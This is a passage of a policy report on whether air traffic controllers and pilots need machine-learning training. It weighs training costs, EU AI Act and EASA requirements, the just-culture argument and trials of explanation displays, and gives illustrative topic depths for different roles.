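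### Cost compared with classroom hours

No published study compares the cost of these exercises with the cost of a lecture, so the comparison here is inferred from invented figures. Suppose a provider trains 200 controllers in groups of eight for half a day. A lecture needs one instructor per group. The practical course also gives each controller an hour and a half of one-on-one time with an instructor for simulator runs and debriefing.

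| Staff hours per controller | Classroom | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own time | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Instructor's time | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Preparation (20 or 80 hours, shared by 200 people) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.6 | 6.2 |

On these figures, practice takes about a third more staff time, plus the cost of the simulator. A small unit would spend more per person, because the same preparation would serve fewer people. The largest item, controllers' time away from traffic, is the same for both.

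Practice is probably worth the extra cost for failures that operators have to notice without prompting. The closest evidence comes from the Berlin study, where the first missed alarm caught 80 per cent of people unprepared if they had only been warned, and 18 per cent if they had practised. A four-hour lesson teaches much more than a warning, so the advantage of practice over a classroom course could be smaller. Both groups trained for the same number of hours and differed only in whether the aid failed during training. If operators will practise with a new tool in the simulator anyway, adding a few failures would require little beyond preparation and debriefing.

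A classroom briefing and a written list are probably enough to teach limits that operators can look up, such as a runway the tool does not cover. Simulator time is better used for missing alerts and believable wrong figures, which operators have to detect while busy with other traffic.

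## What the law and aviation regulators require

No European rule in force sets out what a controller or pilot must know about machine learning. Licensing rules already require training when new equipment makes it necessary, whether or not the equipment contains a learned model. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy, but lawmakers softened that duty in July 2026. EASA has written AI-specific training provisions, so far only as guidance, and has proposed specifications for the AI systems themselves.

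| Text | Status in October 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew and controller licensing rules | Binding | Adopted in 2011 (aircrew) and 2015 (controllers) |
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Binding | Since 2 February 2025; present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (human oversight) | Adopted, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system |
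| EASA's specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) | Proposed | 10 November 2025 |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | March 2024 |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

### Article 4 before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to companies that develop AI systems, which the Act calls "providers", and to organisations that use them in their work, which it calls "deployers". An airline or an air navigation service provider can be a deployer. The Act's term "operator" covers all these organisations, not the individual controller or pilot.

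Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) compares the old and new versions of the EU's AI literacy requirement. From 2 February 2025, organisations had to do their best to bring the staff concerned to "a sufficient level of AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but a new sentence states that they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still take account of people's technical knowledge, experience and training, and of the context in which they will use the system.

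Suppose an air navigation service provider gives 200 controllers a half-day course, and 30 still cannot explain why a tool's 99 per cent confidence might be wrong. Under the old wording, an authority could have asked whether those 30 had reached a sufficient level and whether the employer had done its best to help them reach it. Under the new wording, their results alone do not show a breach. An employer that offered no course would still be in breach. One that showed controllers a general video about chatbots would also have a weak defence, because the measures have to suit the context.

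The preamble to the European Union's regulation justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Neither reason has much to do with air traffic control, where employers are mostly large and already train and test their staff. The original proposal went further. According to a Council of the EU summary, it would have shifted responsibility for fostering literacy from companies to the Commission and the member states, while keeping the training obligations of those who deploy high-risk systems.

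More detail may follow, since the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives. The preamble suggests drawing on existing competence frameworks and names one for citizens' digital skills and one for primary and secondary schools, but neither is likely to help a unit decide what its controllers should know about a conflict alert.

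The Act's definition of AI literacy is equally general and mentions no technical concept. *AI literacy*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarises it as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks.

### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly a duty on developers. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a form that enables those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

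- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

To meet this requirement, an arrival-spacing tool would need to show clearly whether 4.2 nautical miles is a legal minimum or a target with a margin. If the software replaced an aircraft type it did not recognise with another without telling the controller, the controller could hardly notice the anomaly, and the design would arguably not meet the requirement.

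Article 26 requires the deployer, in turn, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is stricter than Article 4 because it concerns the particular people who oversee the system. An employer that knows a controller lacks the necessary competence cannot meet the duty by pointing to a course it once offered. A controller who understands the tool but has orders to follow its sequence lacks the authority to oversee it.

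Neither article sets a number of hours, a syllabus or a test. The July regulation postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Which duties reach an airline or air navigation service provider

The Act treats aviation differently from most other industries. Under Article 6(1), an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. Civil aviation's basic law, Regulation 2018/1139, is in Section B of that annex. Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems related to Section B products, plus three articles on supervised testing in some cases. Articles 4, 14 and 26 therefore do not apply to these systems. According to the preamble, the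 sector's own laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15.

It is less clear which aviation tools fall under Section B. The entry for Regulation 2018/1139 refers to the design, production and placing on the market of certain aircraft "where it concerns unmanned aircraft" and the equipment to control them remotely. Read narrowly, it covers drones but not the tools used by airline pilots or air traffic controllers. In *Aerospace Industry*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs takes a wider view and expects many AI systems to count as high-risk because manufacturers use them in aircraft that need type certification, or in their engines, parts and equipment.

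On the narrow reading, a controller's conflict-prediction tool is probably not high-risk by the other route either, since Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure names road traffic but not air traffic. The consequences for the employer differ:

| Duty | Tool is high-risk under Section B | Tool is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support AI literacy | Does not apply directly | Applies directly |
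| Article 14: design for human oversight | Only through aviation rules | Only through aviation rules, if the tool is a safety component |
| Article 26: competent overseers | Does not apply directly, and aviation rules need not copy it | Does not apply |

On either reading, Articles 14 and 26 put no direct duty on an airline or air navigation service provider for the tools its pilots or controllers use. Article 4 certainly covers staff who use an office chatbot, but it may not cover those who rely on a high-risk landing aid. An employer can avoid this uncertainty by including both groups in its literacy measures.

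Article 108 of the AI Act brings the Act's requirements into aviation rules by amending Regulation 2018/1139. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, it has applied since 27 July 2026. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. This duty is the Commission's, so an airline has nothing to comply with until the Commission changes an aviation regulation. The Commission also has room to adapt the requirements to aviation, because it only has to take them into account.

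Section 2 contains Articles 8 to 15, so Article 14 can affect aviation through Article 108. Article 26 is in Section 3, and Article 4 is in an earlier chapter. The Commission therefore has to consider whether a tool's design lets a controller understand its limits, but Article 108 does not require it to consider whether the controller is competent to understand them. Lawmakers may have assumed that licensing rules already covered competence.

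The July regulation widened this route through a change its preamble describes as a technical correction. Article 108 originally covered airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. The European Union has now added the same instruction to seven more articles of Regulation 2018/1139, which give the Commission powers over aircrew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The Commission must therefore consider Article 14 when it writes AI provisions into rules about people as well as equipment. It is hard to say how much this will achieve, because the instruction covers only rules "concerning" AI systems that are safety components, and a licensing syllabus mostly concerns people.

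Much also depends on the new definition of a safety component, which covers any component that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. Systems used solely for efficiency or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A conflict alert clearly qualifies, while a planning tool used only to reduce delays probably does not. An arrival-spacing tool is harder to classify. Its purpose may be to land more aircraft per hour, but a spacing figure that is too small could bring two aircraft too close together. Its developer could reply that the controller still has radar and the legal minimum separation to work from.

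Trials are an exception to this indirect arrangement. The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world testing of high-risk systems in Section B products, under several conditions copied from Article 60. One condition is that the people overseeing the testing are suitably qualified and have the necessary capacity, training and authority. Staff who oversee a trial could therefore have to meet an explicit AI Act standard that stops applying once the system enters normal service.

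### EASA's guidance on training and competence

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper treats training as a way to reduce risks that arise when people are unaware of how AI-based systems behave. It says that everyone who designs, produces or operates aviation systems using AI should receive appropriate information on topics such as:

- basic concepts of AI
- the capability and levels of AI-based systems
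- human factors, including interaction between people and AI, and explainability
- the interface between one AI system and another
- ethics-based assessment
- safety management
- information security management
- any other aspect of AI relevant to the person's post.

The same list applies to design engineers, controllers and chief executives. EASA wants each organisation to develop initial and recurrent awareness programmes for all staff, including top management. It says instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors also need awareness training.

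For people who hold a licence, the paper adds that the initial training for each licence or certificate should cover these topics, and that people should also learn elements specific to the device or environment they will work with. These correspond roughly to machine-learning literacy and system-specific knowledge. EASA asks for both but does not say how to divide the time between them.

Under provision ORG-07, an organisation should adapt its training processes to AI, in particular by establishing the competencies that users need and changing the syllabus to match. Under ORG-08, organisations operating AI-based systems should ensure that end users' licences and certificates account for the specific features of AI. An employer can only partly meet ORG-08, because regulators decide what a licence requires.

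The text refers readers to ORG-06 for awareness programmes, but ORG-06 requires that auditors be able to examine AI systems. It also refers them to ORG-07 for licence training, which ORG-08 covers. EASA probably renumbered the provisions without updating the references. More importantly, the section specifies no hours, pass mark, refresher interval or level of detail, so one unit could teach "basic concepts of AI" in twenty minutes and another in two days, and both could claim to have followed it.

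Elsewhere in the paper, EASA explains why it expects operators to need more knowledge. As systems become more reliable, people may depend on them without fully understanding their limitations, and may not have been trained to recognise failures that spread from one function to another. EASA also expects errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, to become more likely as systems move from helping with a decision (Level 1B) to making some decisions themselves (2A and 2B). Training for a Level 1 tool might therefore not be enough for its successor. EASA cites no experiments in that section to support these expectations.

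The paper also proposes "human-AI resource management", by analogy with crew resource management, the training in communication, decision-making and teamwork that airline crews already receive. So far it is a design objective, and EASA has not written a course on it. Developers should reduce misunderstandings about who does which task, for example by showing the division of tasks clearly.

EASA also says that it will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts fall outside the most demanding assurance levels, which it reserves for items whose failure would have the worst effects. It will reconsider this limit when it has more experience. The first approved tools should therefore be ones where a model's failure is less serious, although these tools can still mislead a controller.

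### What EASA has proposed since

The concept paper is not binding. EASA opened a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, to turn it into rules, and set out the task's terms of reference in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The first two subtasks cover a general framework for trustworthy AI and the generic means of showing compliance with it. The third and fourth adapt the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA intends to amend several regulations, including those on air operations and air traffic management and both licensing regulations. The organisations affected include schools that train pilots and controllers.

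EASA published the first proposal, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA consults on such drafts before it changes its rules or advises the Commission to change a regulation. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). One stated aim is to support systems that are "operationally understandable", which is close to what Article 14 requires of developers. Such a specification can require a display to explain its output, but it does not amend the licensing regulations.

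That work belongs to a second notice, which EASA planned for 2026 but had apparently not published by early summer. The latest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* at the end of May was an update of aerodrome rules, and the next in the series, EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026), concerns environmental protection. Controllers and aircrew therefore had no draft licensing text on AI to comment on. After the second notice appears, EASA still has to consider the comments and the Commission has to adopt any change to the licensing regulations, which usually takes years.

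Issue 03 of the concept paper does not fill the gap in training requirements. EASA's announcement lists advanced automation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) as additions to the technical scope, but mentions no change to licensing or training. EASA also calls Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, so any firmer training requirement will probably have to come through rulemaking.

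EASA seems to connect training with the AI Act. In slides presented in November 2025 and published by ICAO, it put "adapt the training to AI" alongside the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. If the second notice follows the same approach, ORG-07 could become the basis of a binding rule.

### What licensing rules already demand

Regulation 2017/373, which governs air traffic services in the EU, already requires an air navigation service provider to assess the safety of a change, such as the introduction of a machine-learning tool, before putting it into service. The assessment covers people and procedures as well as equipment. If the provider concludes that controllers need training, Regulation 2015/340 requires a conversion course. The training organisation sets the method and length of the course according to the nature and extent of the change, and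 decides how to examine or assess the controllers. Controllers must complete the training before they work in the changed environment.

These rules are binding and apply to any tool, but their effect depends on the safety assessment. An assessor will probably ask for training when a new window appears on the screen. That may be less likely when developers retrain a model and the window looks the same, even though the new version predicts some flights differently. The regulation doesn't explicitly require a course when a model is retrained, or specify what a course on a learned model should contain.

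Regulation 965/2012 on air operations requires airlines to train pilots when a change of equipment or procedures calls for additional knowledge. For a new aircraft type or variant, the manufacturer also supplies operational suitability data, which set the minimum training for the type rating and for differences between variants. If EASA and a manufacturer agreed that pilots needed to know a particular limit of a learned system, they could add it to these data without waiting for a general rule on AI. This would work well for knowledge of a specific system but awkwardly for a general course on machine learning.

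A controller's unit endorsement is valid for at most three years at a time, and the controller needs refresher training and competence assessments to keep it. EU law already allows a unit to include a new tool in its existing competence scheme, but does not require the scheme to mention machine learning.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and ICAO

The United States has the most direct requirement, but it binds only government agencies. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as safety. Agencies must ensure that its operators have enough training and assessment to interpret and act on its output and to manage the risks. They had a year to implement this and the memo's other minimum practices.

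The FAA runs US air traffic control, so the memo can apply to controllers' tools, but not to an airline's cockpit equipment. The agency must first determine that a use is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices in some circumstances. A planning tool such as SMART might not qualify. Where the memo applies, it requires assessment as well as training, which is more than Article 4 of the AI Act requires.

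The FAA's AI roadmap sets no syllabus for pilots or controllers, but general rules partly fill the gap, as they do in Europe. The FAA's training order for controllers provides for supplemental training for new equipment or procedures, and US airlines must train crews on differences between aircraft.

The UK kept the EU's controller licensing regulation in domestic law when it left the Union, so conversion training is still required there. In 2024, the Civil Aviation Authority published a strategy for regulating AI, based on principles such as transparency and accountability. The strategy does not change what a controller or pilot must know to hold a licence.

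The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards that countries put into their own law. Its licensing standards, in Annex 1 to the Chicago Convention, require controllers to know the principles, use and limitations of the equipment used in air traffic control. This requirement is probably the best existing legal basis for teaching controllers about a learned model. "Limitations" clearly includes the traffic and procedures that a tool doesn't cover. "Principles" could include how developers fit a model to data, or only which inputs the tool uses. ICAO leaves that choice to national authorities.

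### A more exact rule from medicine

Under regulations implementing the US Mammography Quality Standards Act, a doctor trained in one type of mammography must complete at least eight hours of training in a new type before interpreting its images independently. The rule specifies the person, the technology and the minimum time, so an inspector can check a certificate against it, but it does not establish that eight hours is enough to make a doctor competent. Such a precise rule can also miss changes that its drafters did not foresee. This one applies to new ways of producing images, so adding AI software that marks suspicious areas on the same kind of image does not by itself trigger the training requirement.

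### Whether any rule names overfitting or the bias-variance trade-off

None of these rules or guidance documents lists overfitting, the bias-variance trade-off, feature engineering or hyper-parameter selection as something an operator must know. The AI Act uses the word "overfitting" in its definition of validation data, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The definition describes data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it to prevent underfitting or overfitting, which is the developer's work. EASA's concept paper covers overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off in its guidance for developers, but its list of training topics mentions only "basic concepts of AI".

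The concepts that regulators do name for users of these systems relate more directly to operational work. Article 14 mentions a system's capacities and limitations, the interpretation of its output and automation bias. EASA adds explainability, and ICAO requires knowledge of the equipment's limitations. Of the seven topics on Baumgartner and Malakis's list, explainability and the limitations of data-driven models therefore have some basis in these texts. A school could teach the other five under EASA's heading of basic concepts, but none of these rules requires controllers to know them.

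## How much to require, and of whom

An authority that requires some knowledge of machine learning has to decide how much. The options range from an hour's briefing to a specialist's education. The lengths in the table are invented to give a sense of scale.

| Requirement | What the operator would learn | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Brief awareness | Which tools contain a learned model, that a wrong output can look normal, who decides, how to report a fault | 1 hour |
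| System-specific knowledge | One tool's inputs, limits, known errors and fallback procedure | 4 hours per tool |
| General grounding | How developers train and test models, overfitting, distribution shift, calibration, why most alerts for a rare event can be false | 16 hours |
| Engineering-level understanding | How to inspect the data, repeat the tests and retrain the model | Months |

### Who wants which level

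Brief awareness training is cheap enough to give to everyone, and people can hardly question a figure sensibly if they don't know that a learned model produced it. EASA's guidance already asks organisations to run awareness programmes for all staff. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, suggests that schools start with an AI training programme, though he means one for their own staff. Awareness may do little for someone who has to catch errors. In the Berlin experiment, four in five people who received only a warning were unprepared for their first missed alarm.

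System-specific knowledge covers nearly everything an operator can act on during a shift. ECA, which represents European pilots, and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, come close to asking for it in their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They want pilots to base their trust in a system on an accurate understanding of how it works and what its limits are, and they call for dedicated training. They single out critical thinking, decision-making under stress and the use of intuition as skills for pilots. They also want tools to present options with a level of confidence. Pilots would then need to know whether anyone had checked the tool's calibration.

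System-specific training has to change with every tool and every major release, and it can cover only known faults.

A general grounding in machine learning would outlast any one tool. It might help with a fault that nobody has listed, and it would let controllers question a supplier's test results before the tool arrives. IFATCA comes closest to this position. Since 2024, its policy has been that controllers should be "thoroughly trained" in new concepts, including AI systems and machine-learning algorithms. Its 2025 paper calls an understanding of machine-learning concepts essential for analysing a tool's results. That claim appears in a list of skills adapted from an article about education in general, so it is weak evidence of what controllers need.

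None of these organisations wants operators to have engineering-level understanding. IFATCA states that controllers do not want training in how the machine is programmed, and that such training should be kept strictly separate from learning to understand its recommendations. The best argument for engineering knowledge applies to the employer. If nobody at an air navigation service provider can examine how a supplier split its data into training and test sets, the provider has to take the supplier's accuracy figure on trust.

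IFATCA's two statements are compatible if training on "algorithms" means learning what a tool tries to achieve and from which data. But IFATCA also asks whether controllers need to understand hyper-parameter selection, so it leaves unclear how far the training should go. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) is more practical. It calls for clear modes, fallback procedures and training for degraded configurations, all of which are system-specific. The working group also plans to produce educational material on AI for IFATCA's members.

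Dispatchers have raised the subject too. A paper submitted to ICAO includes a request for guidance on human oversight of AI-assisted dispatch, and IFALDA, the dispatchers' federation, offers to help.

### The just culture argument

Baumgartner and Malakis argue for training on grounds of fairness, whether or not it improves decisions. EU law defines just culture as one in which operators do not face punishment for acts commensurate with their experience and training, although it does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Their argument has five steps, of which the fourth is implicit:

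1. An organisation should not punish controllers for acts commensurate with their experience and training.
2. Controllers receive no formal training in machine learning or its limitations.
3. A controller who makes an honest mistake with a machine-learning tool has therefore acted in keeping with that training, and it is hard to blame them.
4. The organisation chooses to introduce the tool and controls the training.
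5. The organisation must therefore provide sufficient and appropriate training, or bear the responsibility itself.

The third step does not hold for every mistake. Suppose a controller accepts a tool's suggested heading even though the radar plainly shows that it leads towards a third aircraft. Controllers learn to check for this long before they use any such tool, so the lack of a machine-learning course is a poor excuse for missing it.

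A course may also make no difference to whether blame is fair. Suppose a controller spends two days learning about overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off, but nobody teaches her where the tool gets its data. If, as a result, she accepts a spacing figure based on the wrong aircraft type, blaming her would be as unfair as blaming someone with no training.

The test in both cases is whether training gave the controller the means to act differently. The argument therefore supports adequate training for the tool, but it supports teaching a particular concept only if that concept helps someone notice or handle an error. Baumgartner and Malakis seem to accept this, since they present their list of technical terms as a question and conclude only that training must be sufficient and appropriate.

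A defender of concept teaching could reply that nobody can list every fault in advance. A controller who has learned only the known faults has no relevant training when a new one appears, so the employer should teach general principles as well. This is the best argument from just culture for teaching general principles. It holds only if those principles help people recognise unfamiliar faults, and no experiment has tested that with controllers.

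Matching blame to training can also work against controllers, because more training can then mean more blame. An employer could give everyone a cheap online course and argue after an incident that the controller should have known better. IFATCA guards against this by tying responsibility to control as well as knowledge. It holds that controllers cannot reasonably be fully accountable for errors from opaque tools whose design and validation they cannot influence. ECA and IFALPA start from accountability instead, arguing that because pilots remain accountable for the outcome, they should have control, understanding and authority to match.

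Just culture does not settle legal liability. IFATCA's policy is that controllers are not accountable for incidents that arise from inaccurate data they could not verify, but IFATCA acknowledges that each state's legal system will decide.

### Radar theory and collision-avoidance training

Air traffic controllers already learn the principles of radar theory and data processing in formal and on-the-job training, according to IFATCA. IFATCA doesn't say how many hours this takes, but the word "principles" suggests much less depth than an engineer's training. IFATCA compares the arrival of AI with that of radar in the 1950s, as do Baumgartner and Malakis. If the comparison holds, controllers should perhaps learn the principles of machine learning too.

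Radar theory is useful to a controller because it predicts what will appear on the screen. A ground radar cannot detect aircraft below its horizon, for example. If the antenna is near ground level and nothing blocks its view,

distance in nautical miles ≈ 1.23 × √(height in feet)

An aircraft at 3,000 ft therefore disappears from any manufacturer's radar at about 67 nautical miles. A controller who knows this will not be surprised when a distant aircraft descends and its symbol vanishes.

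Much of machine-learning theory does not let operators make predictions of this kind. A controller who understands distribution shift knows that a model may perform badly on unfamiliar traffic, but she cannot work out which procedures or aircraft types will cause trouble. The developer has to find that out by testing the tool, and publish the results. Some ideas are more useful to operators, such as the fact that when conflicts are rarer, a smaller share of alerts are real. A controller can apply that to any alerting tool. The radar comparison supports teaching ideas like that one, but gives little reason to teach hyper-parameter selection.

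Pilots' training on collision-avoidance systems is a closer comparison in one respect, because the equipment gives advice. Standard training guidance combines theory with simulator practice. The theory is almost entirely specific to the system and covers how it detects other aircraft, when it issues alerts and what it cannot do. The system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, for instance, and it withholds some instructions close to the ground. Pilots do not have to study the calculations that choose between a climb and a descent.

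This precedent has limits. Pilots have to follow a collision-avoidance instruction at once, but a controller has to judge whether to accept a suggested heading, so she needs to know more about when the tool goes wrong.

### Whether explanations on the screen can replace training

Designers could also show operators the reasons for each output. An on-screen explanation appears when the operator needs it, concerns the case at hand and takes no classroom time. If these explanations work, operators may need little literacy training.

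Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three displays on 21 people at a French training centre. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, and ten were students near the end of their course. The tool used a genetic algorithm to suggest ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Such an algorithm generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and alters and recombines them over many rounds. The tool did not learn from past data, so it could not overfit to training data, but its users still had to judge suggestions they had not produced.

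The plain display showed the suggested paths and the instructions to give. The heat map added the areas the algorithm had explored, with green for safe paths and red for conflicts. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest point at which the controller could act.

All 11 experts preferred the plain display, and so did six of the ten students. The group as a whole rated it easier to understand than the storyboard. The experts liked it mainly because they could decide faster. Participants had up to a minute to study each display and could move on after 30 seconds. In a sector with 20 suggestions an hour, spending even 30 seconds on each would take ten minutes of the controller's attention.

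Some experts said they would need more information and training on the algorithm before they could trust it. One of their complaints suggests that they needed a brief explanation of how it scored solutions rather than a general course. Experienced controllers often move several aircraft so that no single flight bears too much of the burden, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer. It scored solutions by the duration of any conflict, the length of the paths and the number of turns, none of which rewards sharing the burden.

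Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) viewed the heat map more favourably in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. Electrical recordings of brain activity indicated lower mental workload with the heat map than with the plain display (p = 0.034). Participants also reported being more willing to use it (p = 0.048).

This evidence is probably not independent of the earlier trial, because the participants' number, ages and sexes match exactly. Hurter and colleagues had combined the same two questions, about liking the interface and wanting to use it, and found a significant preference for the plain display. Cartocci and colleagues left out the storyboard and analysed one scenario per display instead of two, which may explain part of the difference. The two analyses are little help in choosing a display, because they reached opposite results from what appear to be the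 same people.

The effect on workload was also small. Display choice accounted for under 2 per cent of the variation in the workload index, and most of the variation came from differences between individuals. Lower workload can be a good sign, but it can also mean that people are checking less. Neither analysis measured whether controllers made better decisions.

The MAHALO project ran larger trials with machine-learning models. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed results from 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden, after excluding two with faulty data. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, report 35 participants in total.

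Each controller received nine suggested headings for each of two conflicts. The simplest display showed only the new heading. A second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and a third also gave the tool's target distance between the aircraft in text. Some suggestions imitated the individual controller's habits, some imitated the group's, and others came from a model optimised without regard to either.

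The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, though their responses tended to be less favourable when they had more explanation. This seems to be partly because the explanations let controllers compare the tool's target separation with their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised model's typically left the separation unchanged, while those with a different preference changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

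The explanations worked in the sense that controllers learned the tool's objective, and some of them preferred a different one. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should support an informed decision, which may mean less agreement with the tool. However, the trial did not vary whether the advice was safe, so it cannot show whether explanations help people reject unsafe advice. The controllers had also solved versions of both conflicts several times weeks earlier, so they probably needed less explanation than someone seeing the traffic for the first time.

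Operators also need training to read explanations. The coloured areas of the French heat map come from paths the algorithm tried, so a blank area may be safe but unexplored. Where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass only if the other one also turns far enough. A controller who did not know these conventions could misread the display badly. Good explanations may reduce the need for general theory, but they add to what a system-specific course has to cover.

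Participants in the French trial suggested a compromise in which trainees study the fuller explanations and then work with a plain display on duty. Two of them warned against starting too early, because trainees might copy the tool's strategies before developing their own.

### Hours, staffing and false confidence

Air navigation service providers already need more training capacity to increase the number of licensed controllers, and some have turned to outside schools, according to IFATCA's *Outsourcing Initial Training* (2026). Lessons on machine learning would compete for the same instructors and take working controllers away from traffic.

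At the invented course lengths given earlier, training 200 controllers would take 200 hours for brief awareness, 800 for one tool's course and 3,200 for a general grounding. If a controller works 1,500 hours a year, the general grounding would take slightly more than two controllers' annual working hours.

A general course could reduce total training time by shortening later courses on particular tools. If it lasts G hours and saves s hours on each tool, it breaks even after G/s tools. A 16-hour course that cuts each four-hour tool course to three hours breaks even at the sixteenth tool, which few controllers will ever reach, while a two-hour course with the same saving breaks even at the second. On these figures, teaching a few general ideas along with the first tool makes more sense than running a separate two-day course.

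New entrants are easier to teach because they are already in the classroom. EASA's *ED Decision 2026/004/R* (2026) updates the guidance on initial training to harmonise what new controllers can do when they qualify. A short module in initial training would eventually reach all new controllers, but not those already in service. IFATCA suggests removing requirements for skills that controllers no longer need, which could free some hours, but admits that these skills are hard to identify.

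Someone with a certificate in machine learning may also feel able to spot errors that nothing on the screen reveals. The evidence that a little knowledge causes this overconfidence is weak, but an employer can guard against it by ending the course with an exercise that includes wrong outputs.

### A conflict-resolution tool worked through

The tool and figures in this example are invented. Two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots, one eastbound and one northbound. In four minutes, both will reach the point where their tracks cross. The tool, which learned from controllers' past solutions, suggests turning the eastbound aircraft 15 degrees right so that it passes behind the other, and predicts a closest distance of 5.9 nautical miles. The minimum separation in this sector is 5 nautical miles.

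But the controller has just told the northbound aircraft to slow to 430 knots. The tool takes speeds from the flight plan and does not receive the instruction. The northbound aircraft will now reach the crossing point later, so the suggested turn would bring the two within 4.0 miles of each other. Turning the eastbound aircraft 15 degrees left, so that it passes in front, would keep them 9.1 miles apart. These distances ignore the time the aircraft take to turn and slow down.

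| Controller's knowledge | Use in this case |
|---|---|
| Brief awareness | She has a reason to be careful with every suggestion, but no clue that this one is wrong. |
| System-specific knowledge | She knows that the tool does not receive speed instructions, so she checks the distance herself. |
| General grounding | She knows that models often lack important inputs, but would have to look up which ones. |
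| Engineering-level understanding | She could find the fault afterwards, but not within four minutes. |

The example favours system-specific knowledge because the fault has a known cause. If the tool performed badly in an untested traffic pattern, a controller who understood distribution shift might be more cautious, although she still could not tell which suggestions were wrong. Better design would help more than any of the courses. The display could show the speeds used in the prediction, or the developer could connect the tool to the system where controllers enter instructions.

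### Topics and depth for each role

Controllers share responsibility for the tool with other staff. Baumgartner and Malakis regard the "black box" as the responsibility of the whole organisation, including engineers, testers, safety staff and technicians. Existing standards offer these people little help. A paper submitted to ICAO (2025) points out that the competency frameworks for controllers, technicians and safety inspectors assume a conventional working environment, which AI has since changed. Another paper submitted to ICAO reports that the technicians' federation, IFATSEA, favours competency-based training. The paper also warns of the risks when staff know too little about how different systems affect one another.

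The table below gives illustrative requirements for the conflict-resolution tool in the example. "Rule" means the person can apply a stated rule. "Explain" means they can explain the idea and apply it to a new case. "Test" means they can check the idea against data.

| Topic | Controller | Supervisor | Instructor | Safety assessor | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's inputs, limits, known errors and fallback | Explain | Explain | Explain | Test | Explain |
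| Calibration and false alerts | Rule | Explain | Explain | Test | Rule |
| Distribution shift | Rule | Explain | Explain | Test | Explain |
| Quality of live data | Rule | Rule | Explain | Test | Test |
| Overfitting and how developers split the data | None | None | Explain | Test | None |
| Bias-variance trade-off, feature engineering and hyper-parameters | None | None | None | Explain | None |

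The controller might follow a rule to recheck any suggestion after giving a speed instruction. The supervisor may have to stop the whole room from using the tool, for example when storms close the usual routes, so they need to recognise a change that affects every position. Instructors need to explain why a tool failed in an exercise and answer questions that the briefing does not cover.

The safety assessor needs the most theory because they have time to examine the evidence and the authority to reject it. Technicians mainly need to know how a faulty data feed or a new software release could change the tool's output. IFATCA wants controllers to take part in every stage of a tool's development. Those who join a design team would need at least as much theory as the instructor.

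The allocation should change with the tool's authority and the time available to check it. The next table is also an illustration.

| Tool | Time to check | Change from the allocation above |
|---|---|---|
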